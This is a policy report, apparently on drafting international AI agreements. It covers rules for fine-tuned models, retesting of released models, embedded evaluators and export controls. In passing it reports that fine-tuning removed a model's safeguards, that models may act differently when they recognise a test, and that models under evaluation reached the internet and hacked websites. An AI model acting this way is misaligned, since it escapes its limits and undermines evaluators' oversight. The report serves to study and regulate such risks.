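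The freedom to choose whether to apply the Convention's main obligations to private actors probably also made it easier for governments with very different laws to sign. The drafters expect parties that do not apply them to private actors to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the organisation's site, describes the guidance as an "internationally agreed, government-backed tool" that companies can use to show they deserve trust. But two years after the Convention opened, one of its 21 signatories has ratified it, which is weak evidence that flexible wording leads states to commit quickly.

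Whether this defence succeeds depends on the agreement's purpose. General principles can work well when the aim is to bring national laws closer together, since each state can judge its own progress. They work badly when two rivals each accept limits only because the other does. Each would need to know whether the other had broken the agreement, and neither can measure compliance with a duty that applies only "where appropriate".

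Drafters can still take much from these texts. The OECD's definition of an AI system is already familiar to many governments and, unlike a definition based on parameters, can include a scaffold. The OECD has also defined an AI incident, which covers harm from the use of a system as well as from its development or malfunction, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to such harm. An agreement could use both terms to define what must be reported. "Significantly modified" is a sound trigger for new tests if an annex defines it, and a technical body can update the annex as scaffolds and training methods change.

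Drafters could instead add a protocol to the Convention, whose preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. They would not have to renegotiate the definitions and institutions. But unless the protocol departed from them, the exclusions for defence and national security would still apply, and China would still need an invitation to join.

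## Setting a rule for fine-tuning and other modification

To make the Council of Europe's phrase "significantly modified" enforceable, a drafter has to decide what counts as a modification, what triggers a duty, who bears it and what it requires. The European Union has the most detailed rule, which depends mainly on how much compute the modifier used. This rule suits the rare modifier with a large cluster but does little about small, targeted fine-tunes, so an international agreement also needs a trigger that does not depend on compute.

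### What counts as a modification

The MIRI draft covers only computation that optimises a model's parameters. A draft American statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball is similarly limited to changes in a model's weights, and makes anyone who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies" them the developer of the result. Under that wording, a hobbyist who trains a published model for ten minutes would be a developer, but a company that builds a powerful scaffold would not.

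*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses a much broader definition, which includes anyone who changes another party's model, whether by altering its weights or by adding something external such as a scaffold. This covers a great many people. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

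Drafters can still use the broad definition, because the trigger determines who has to do anything. A narrow definition is riskier, since no trigger can cover an activity that the definition leaves out.

### What triggers a duty

According to Williams and colleagues, a good trigger would track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and avoid covering too many people. No available trigger does all of this.

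| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of original compute | More than a third of the original training compute | Treats modifiers of small and large models alike | Requires the original figure |
| Absolute compute | More than 10²³ FLOP | Does not require the original figure | Omits cheap fine-tuning, and a modifier can stop just below the line |
| Measured capability | A marked improvement on tests of dangerous abilities | Closest to the actual risk | Someone has to test the model, and can do so only after the change |
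| Altered safeguards | Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests | Covers cheap, deliberate removal | Modifiers can weaken safeguards without noticing |
| Purpose or data | Fine-tuning on data about biological weapons | Aims at the worst uses | Weapons data is hard to separate from ordinary biology |

A trigger based on compute alone would miss much of the danger. Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model in a narrow field with well under 1% of the compute used to train it, and removing safeguards also takes little compute. Williams and colleagues cite researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service until it acted on harmful instructions. Another team found that fine-tuning on common, harmless data sets could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A rule about safeguards should therefore apply only to people who alter them "knowingly", so that it does not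 penalise those who weaken them unintentionally.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act recognises that modifying a model can create a new one, but does not specify when the modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test for this.

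The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run. It treats any later work by the original provider, or by others on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model, whether that work happens before or after release. A developer therefore cannot avoid its duties by calling each update a new model. If Moonshot built K2.5 by continuing to train K2, the compute from both long runs would count towards one total.

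Someone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. It chose a share over a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more compute. It also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

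Some modifiers cannot be expected to know the original figure and have no way to estimate it. For them the Commission substitutes a fixed trigger:

- If the original model poses a systemic risk, the trigger is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as its indication that a model is general-purpose. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that line and another 126 possible ones, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

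How compute is counted also depends on the model. To decide whether a model poses a systemic risk, developers must include nearly all compute that contributed to its capabilities, even compute used for private synthetic data that they later discarded. For other models, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts. This arguably excludes practice attempts in reinforcement learning, which can be a large part of a modifier's work. When a developer distils one model into another, the compute that trained the teacher does not count either.

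A customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service may not count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, taking into account who controls the weights.

#### What a modifier has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

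Modifiers who publish their model's parameters under a free and open-source licence, without charging for the model, are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses a systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

#### Legal force and changes in 2026

The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model's recall. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

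The EU amended its AI rules in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the Council approved in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the ALFIE research project, lists its main effects as later deadlines for some duties, simpler duties for smaller organisations, and tighter restrictions on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material. None of these changes the one-third rule, which comes from the Commission's guidelines and not from the Act. As late as May 2026, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, offered only the July 2025 version. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines whenever it sees the need, so treaty drafters should write out any rule they borrow instead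 of referring to the guidelines.

A drafter would also have to decide how firm the threshold should be. In the guidelines, a third is an "indicative criterion", so the European Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant. The Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, describing modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they exceed a third. A firm threshold would work better for rival states that need to check each other's compliance.

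### A worked case

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the estimate that Ruiloba Portilla used. This makes it a general-purpose model under the Commission's criterion, but it is below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A third of its training compute is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 16 times the MIRI draft's post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP.

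The table shows what would happen to fine-tunes of different sizes, with the time each would take on 16 H100s at full speed.

| Size of fine-tune | Time | EU, original compute known | EU, original compute unknown | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7 days | No duty | No duty | Allowed without a report |
| 5 × 10²² FLOP | 37 days | No duty | Modifier becomes provider | Allowed with a report and approval |
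| 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 year | No duty | Modifier becomes provider | Banned |
| 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years | Modifier becomes provider | Modifier becomes provider | Banned |

A fine-tune of 10²² FLOP triggers neither rule, although it uses about a thousand times as much compute as the one that trained Toolformer to use tools. In the third row, the MIRI draft would ban a fine-tune that the EU would not require the modifier to document.

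If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute, the EU trigger falls from 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a factor of about fifty. Modifiers of a secretive developer's model can therefore have duties that modifiers of a well-documented model do not. In this case an estimate is available, so a modifier could hardly claim to be unable to make one. However, the Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate, which would put the trigger anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

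Even the largest fine-tune in the table would give the modifier few safety-related duties. The fine-tune and the original training together used 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. If the modifier published the result under a free licence, the only remaining duties would concern copyright and training data.

The rule works better for Composer 2.5. Moonshot's two long runs used roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, so the trigger would be 2 × 10²⁴, and Cursor used about 17 times that. The Commission also counts the compute behind any weights that a developer builds on, so the total of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would create a presumption of systemic risk as well. When the Commission wrote the rule, it expected few modifiers to reach a third of the original model's training compute, and it described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

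Using a share of the original compute has two further problems. First, the permitted modification grows with the model. Someone could add 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to a model trained on 10²⁷ without becoming a provider, although that addition is thirty times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Second, there is a gap just below that threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer trains a model on 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds the threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute. The original developer did not make the change and the modifier is not a provider, so it is unclear whether either has the duties for systemic risk. The Commission could close the gap by applying its general test of significant change.

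### Who should bear the duty

Williams and colleagues set out the case for directly regulating modifiers, whom they call downstream developers. A regulator could act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. Well-meaning modifiers would know what the law expects of them. Even a light duty to register would show regulators who is modifying what, and therefore whether stricter rules are needed. If modifiers have no legal duties of their own, they can undo the safeguards that the law required of the original developer.

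However, the number of regulated parties would rise from a handful to thousands. The costs would fall hardest on small firms, some of which would leave the market or ignore the rules because they expected nobody to check. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to judge what they have changed. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, although they suggest such cases are hard to trace.

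The alternative is to make the original developer responsible for limiting what others can do with its model. It could test how dangerous the model becomes after fine-tuning, check who its customers are, cap the size of fine-tunes on its service and cut off customers who remove safeguards. Several developers already do some of this, and regulators would have few companies to supervise. However, no developer can predict every modification, and one that fears punishment might ban modification altogether or monitor its customers heavily. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent from doing. The EU's treatment of work done on the provider's behalf would help to close that loophole.

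Williams and colleagues favour regulating the original developers first, with voluntary guidance for everyone, and adding duties for modifiers if harm from modified models continues. The scheme they sketch for that second stage would apply only to modifiers of a model that the law already regulates, and only if they knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had other reasons to think their changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, much better results on tasks from high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. These modifiers would have to register and then show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that new safeguards dealt with it.

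This is a better design than a compute trigger alone, because it covers someone who strips out safeguards for a few dollars. Its weakness is that it applies only if the law already regulates the original model. If the law covered only models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the scheme would impose no duty on anyone who modified gpt-oss-120b or K2.5, including Cursor when it took K2.5 past the threshold. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a less advanced model could become dangerous after enough improvement. An agreement could solve this by applying the test to the modified model as well as to the original.

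### Making the original developer pay for harm

Liability law can hold developers responsible for derivative models without prescribing what they must do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American state legislatures, would impose strict liability, so victims would not need to prove the developer was careless. According to the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), this would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to catastrophes such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

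The bill would make a developer that publishes a model's weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative for five years after release. Where several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. The bill would exempt deployers, end users, universities and companies that build the model into products, and would void contracts that shift the cost onto them.

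The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to small firms that cannot test or fix the model. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to make a model safe before release, including against modifications they expect.

The main difficulty with liability is foreseeability. The European Commission justifies putting duties on large-scale modifiers by arguing that the original provider could not have foreseen the change in risk. A developer facing a lawsuit would make the same argument. It would be much weaker if the modifier had cheaply removed safeguards, which researchers have repeatedly shown is possible. Liability also applies only after the harm, and a company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting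 liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for similar disasters if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

The threshold also limits the effect of the institute's bill. That threshold is about twenty times the training compute of gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI would have no obligations under the bill for that model's derivatives. On the rough estimates above, Moonshot would also have none for derivatives of K2.5, and Cursor would have none for Composer 2.5.

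### What happens to open-weight models

Each option has a different effect once a developer has published a model's weights.

| Option | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|
| The EU's one-third rule | Applies to large modifiers, with fewer duties if they publish the result free of charge |
| Absolute cap on compute | Applies equally to open and closed models, but is enforceable only where inspectors can find the chips |
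| Duties on modifiers for altering safeguards | Apply whatever the compute, but authorities must identify the modifier |
| Duties on the original developer | Effective mainly before publication |
| Liability for derivatives | Makes publication riskier for the developer, for as long as liability lasts |

Once a model's weights are published, the original developer can no longer monitor fine-tuning or withdraw access, so any further duty has to fall on the modifiers. They are at least better able to meet it than customers of a closed service, because they hold the full model and can test it and add safeguards. But someone who wants help with a weapon will not register, and a fine-tune that takes a few hours on one chip leaves little for an inspector to find. If such a fine-tune could make a model catastrophically dangerous, an agreement would have to require the developer to fine-tune the model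 for dangerous abilities itself before publishing it, and to withhold the weights if the result fails an agreed test. This would be a substantial loss to researchers and small companies, so drafters should reserve the requirement for the most capable models.

### A possible clause

An agreement could define modification broadly and use separate triggers for notice and for proof of safety.

An absolute compute threshold for requiring notice is better than one set as a share of the original model's training compute. Inspectors need not know the original figure, and the threshold does not rise for models trained with more compute. A reasonable threshold is 10²³ FLOP, counting all of one modifier's runs on a model over twelve months and the inference used for practice attempts. That much compute would cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental prices, so hobbyists would not have to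 give notice. An agreement that bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, would need a lower threshold for notice.

The notice should name the model the modifier started from. Williams and colleagues point to European food law, which requires a business to know who supplied each product and who bought it. Under a similar duty, regulators would have known at launch that Composer 2 came from K2.5.

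Anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a model on an agreed list, or trains it for a listed dangerous ability, should have to show before releasing the new version that it is no more dangerous than the original or that new safeguards make up for the added danger. This duty to prove safety should apply at any level of compute. The agreement's technical body would choose the listed models by testing them, so a model like gpt-oss-120b could be included despite its modest training compute.

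## Requiring released models to be tested again

A test at release covers one version of a model, in one scaffold, with one token budget, and all three can change within weeks. An agreement can require a new test whenever something important changes or enough time has passed. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies already comes close to requiring this, but it leaves most of the details to the companies.

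### Why a release test goes out of date

The main reason is that users and developers keep improving the model with extra inference, tools and fine-tuning.

The original test may also have been faulty. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during its evaluations, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old test runs. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic was also late to discover that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that it downgraded a verdict it had published in February.

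Release tests miss some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks can arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and others depend on how well the company monitors it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

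### What the EU code requires

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

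Signatories commit to two levels of testing. The lighter level consists of quick, often automated tests at "trigger points". Each company defines its own, using measures such as elapsed time, training compute, user access, inference compute or the tools available to the model. The full level is a complete risk assessment, which a company carries out before release. It must do so again when it has reason to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include:

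- further post-training, additional tools or an increase in inference compute that materially changes the model;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- better test methods that cast doubt on the earlier results.

If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. It must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is about as safe as one the company has already assessed.

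The company must also monitor the model after release and give some independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and serious harm to someone's health within fifteen.

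### Whether EU law is silent on inference

The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold does not count inference compute, but the duties that apply above it take inference into account. Inference compute is one of the code's suggested trigger points, and an increase in it can require a new risk assessment. One of the code's opening principles is that companies should consider "the computing resources available at inference time" as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The code's testing standard also mentions adjusting the compute a model uses during a test.

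However, these provisions are much weaker than a limit on inference. The code is voluntary, and it lists inference compute only as an example of a trigger point, which a company may leave out. The provisions also cover only models that already count as posing a systemic risk. On the earlier estimate, Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so no amount of inference would bring it over the threshold, although the Commission can designate a model individually. The duties fall on the provider, so the code doesn't bind a customer who uses a thousand times the normal inference on rented machines.

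The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to consider thresholds based on something other than compute.

### Company policies and American laws

Two leading companies once had numerical triggers for testing models again. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions of both documents dropped these figures.

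Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic committed to publishing every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report before releasing a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The largest developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to closely follow SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days.

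| Text | What starts a new assessment or report | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Material change, including in tools or inference compute; serious incident | Six months, for the most capable models |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Mainly the passage of time | Three to six months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Significant change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as opening it to fine-tuning; unexpected gain in capability | None |
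| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Left to the company, which promises regular evaluation | None |
| SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | None for released models; about three months for summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |

Only the EU code lists inference compute as a reason to test a model again. The American laws also would not require another test for a new scaffold unless the developer decided that it was a substantial modification of the model.

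### How often companies retest

There is little public evidence, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which published Risk Reports in February and August 2026. The August report reassessed more than the newest models' scores. Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

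But a new report does not mean that anyone has tested the older models again. Judging by its contents list, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates its part on misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The section on all other models takes up about one of the report's 186 pages.

Outside reviews have taken about three months, by which time the next report could already be due. METR (2026) published its review of part of the February report in May, and accepted the conclusion partly because of evidence that had appeared after the model's release. Its review of the same part of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought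 those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to retesting is cost. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Running a model through a test costs much less. If a tester gave a model 100 tasks, repeated each five times, and allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the larger budget in AISI's cyber tests, the run would cost at most $62,500 at Composer 2.5's output price and at most $1.25 million at GPT-6 Astra's. Skilled staff are probably the scarcer resource, because the EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Using short automated tests to decide when a full one is necessary, as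 the code does, would save most of that time.

Weak elicitation, which makes a model look less capable than it is, is harder to deal with. Under the EU code, testers must at least match the abilities of relevant attackers and the tools that users are likely to have. They must also use state-of-the-art methods, and the company is the first to interpret what that means. Even when a second test is well run, a higher score may reflect a better tester instead of a better model. To tell which, the tester can repeat the old test's setup alongside the new one.

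Open-weight models are different because nobody can recall the copies. But anyone can test them, so an international body would not need the developer's permission or have to trust the developer's results. After a bad result, inference providers could still stop hosting the model, the people who defend likely targets could be warned, and the developer could be persuaded to hold back a successor. None of this would stop someone who already has a copy from using it. The test before publication therefore has to allow a larger margin for later improvements than it would for a model that the developer can withdraw.

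The remaining objection is that companies control the results. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded by accepting embedded assessors, outside experts who work inside the company. Both had pledged to work with independent evaluators under a White House accord, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a METR team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

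| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited by agreed rules | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

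The terms for METR at Anthropic come from *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The terms at OpenAI come from *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

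These arrangements improve on sending a finished model to an outside tester but have obvious gaps. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

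The public may not learn much even when evaluators have wide access. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to send the full results to a public authority, as the EU code does, instead of leaving readers to trust a summary.

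OpenAI's first assessments focus on models in training and internal use, so they would not replace repeat tests of released models. The companies also agreed to the arrangements voluntarily. A treaty could adopt the assessors' right to explain what they were not allowed to see or publish, but it should not let a company choose its own assessors.

### What must follow a bad result

A test matters little if the company can decide afterwards what the result means. Under the EU code, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must not go ahead with the model. It must add safeguards and assess the model again, and restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary.

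Anthropic's policy is looser for automated AI research. GovAI notes that, on reaching that threshold, Anthropic committed to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company describes as "no hard commitments". The person who led the policy's rewrite accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the earlier version bound Anthropic to pause on its own, but argues that stopping alone does little good if competitors carry on. An international agreement would largely solve this problem by binding competitors too.

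Companies can also change a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic reworded its thresholds for AI research and biological weapons between its February and August reports. Mowshowitz expects companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Sometimes they will be right to do so, but rival states could not rely on limits that a company can rewrite after seeing a model's test results.

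### A sample clause

The following clause assumes a technical body like the one in the MIRI draft, with an annex that sets the tests, margins and limits.

> 1. This article applies to every released model on the Technical Body's list. "Provider" means whoever offers the model, or a modified version of it, to others.
> 2. The provider must run a short test within 10 business days each time:
>    (a) training since the last full test grows by another 10²⁴ FLOP, including inference used to produce training data;
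>    (b) a serious incident involves the model or a similar one; or
>    (c) the Technical Body announces that a new public method substantially improves such models.
> 3. The provider must also run a short test before offering the model with a new kind of tool or scaffold, or with at least ten times the inference per task allowed in the last full test.
> 4. An independent tester must run a full test before release, every six months afterwards, and within 30 business days of any short test whose score exceeds that of the last full test by more than the agreed margin.
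> 5. In a full test, the tester must use the version with the fewest safeguards, the best available scaffold, and enough tokens that adding more would not raise the score, up to the maximum set in the annex. The tester must also repeat the previous full test's setup.
> 6. The national authority must choose the tester from the Technical Body's list and pay for the test from a levy on providers.
> 7. The tester must send the full results to the authority and the Technical Body within five business days. The authority must publish the outcome within 30 business days and describe the kinds of information it has withheld.
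> 8. If the model reaches a limit, the provider must withdraw it within two business days or restrict it to a form that the tester expects to pass. A full test must confirm within 30 business days that the restricted form passes. Nobody may relax a limit for a model after a test of that model has begun.
> 9. If the model's weights are public, the Technical Body must arrange the tests. Each state must make inference providers in its territory comply with paragraph 8.

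By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much inference is equivalent to about five times as much training compute, which falls between Anthropic's former fourfold trigger and Google DeepMind's former sixfold one. The compute trigger of 10²⁴ FLOP is ten times the 10²³ suggested earlier for giving notice of a modification, because 100 H100s running continuously would reach 10²³ every 12 days. Even 10²⁴ may be too low for a company that trains its released models on thousands of chips, so the annex should allow it to combine tests. The six-month interval comes from the EU code.

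### One year under the clause

Suppose a company releases a closed model on 4 January 2027. The model passes a full test with 10 million tokens per task, and the company then keeps updating it on 100 H100s running at full speed.

| Month | Event | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Release | Full | Passes |
| March | Company plans a mode that allows 100 million tokens per task | Short, before launch | Within the margin, so the mode goes ahead |
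| May | Updates reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Short | Hacking score exceeds the margin |
| June | Follow-up to the May result | Full | Below the limit; six-month clock restarts |
| August | A customer's agent breaks into a hospital's records | Short | Exceeds the margin with a scaffold that the attacker found online |
| September | Follow-up to the August result | Full | Reaches the limit for hacking; company restricts the new mode to verified customers |
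| October | Check on the restriction | Full | Passes; next full test due in April 2028 |

The company would go through four full tests and three short ones. At GPT-6 Astra's prices and the test size above, running the model for the four full tests would cost at most $5 million, before staff costs. This would be a heavy burden for a company with few customers, so the Technical Body should list only models whose dangerous abilities come close to a limit.

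The clause would not have prevented the August break-in, because the online scaffold was already available. A short test would have come sooner only if the Technical Body had noticed the scaffold and announced it under paragraph 2(c). Someone there would therefore have to follow new scaffolds and try them on listed models.

The outcome would be worse if the company had published the weights in January. A user could have raised the token budget in March without telling anyone. After the September test, inference providers in member states would have to restrict the model, but the attacker could keep running a private copy.

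## Controlling agent code by export list, and the intrusion-software precedent

Retesting a model does not stop the spread of scaffolds like the one the attacker found online in the example above. States could try to restrict dangerous scaffolds with export licences, as many have done since 2013 for tools that break into computers. That precedent is discouraging because the United States took eight years to put the controls into force, the rules exempt software that is already public, and there is little evidence that the spyware trade shrank. Scaffolds would be harder to control than spyware because they are easier to write and replace.

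### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The controls on hacking tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary regime in which 42 states agree on two lists of sensitive items and control their export under national law. One list covers weapons, and the other covers dual-use items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War body of 17 states that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. COCOM's members could review and veto one another's exports. Under Wassenaar, each government decides alone whether to grant a licence, according to the Arrangement's *About Us* page, and reports certain sales and refusals to the other members every six months.

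An Experts Group discusses changes to the lists, and a meeting of all members, usually held each December, adopts them by consensus. Any member, including Russia, can therefore block a new entry. Under the selection criteria published by the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a listed dual-use item should be a major or key element of military capability. Members should also consider whether non-members already sell the item, and whether they can control its export effectively and specify it clearly and objectively.

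An agreed entry has no effect until each government puts it into national law. Korzak (2025) points out in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* that even then, the entry covers only transfers. A company can still develop, own and use a listed item at home.

China, Israel and Brazil are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that the war between Russia and Ukraine, both members, continues to affect the Arrangement, but that its lists still receive incremental updates. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) highlights changes to the entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and mentions none on AI or hacking tools. Some members go further than the consensus. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports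 that the EU's latest list includes additional commitments its member states accepted within the Arrangement.

### From spyware scandals to the 2013 entries

After the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, evidence emerged that governments had used spyware from Western companies, including Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team, to commit human rights abuses. Campaigners called for export restrictions. Existing rules covered such products only incidentally. For example, according to the digital rights group Access Now, the United Kingdom had controlled the sale of at least one because it used encryption.

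In 2013 the Wassenaar members added two kinds of item to the dual-use list. The first was equipment that monitors internet traffic on the scale of a city or a country, which caused little dispute. The second concerned "intrusion software". To meet the definition, software must avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or make a program depart from its normal course and run instructions from outside.

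The members listed the hardware and software used for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it. They also listed the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. "Technology" in export law means information, such as plans, instructions or technical help.

People involved in the negotiations explained this choice to Just Security, a law and policy site, soon afterwards. They wanted to restrict commercial systems such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police. They did not want to restrict exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, because security researchers exchange them for legitimate purposes.

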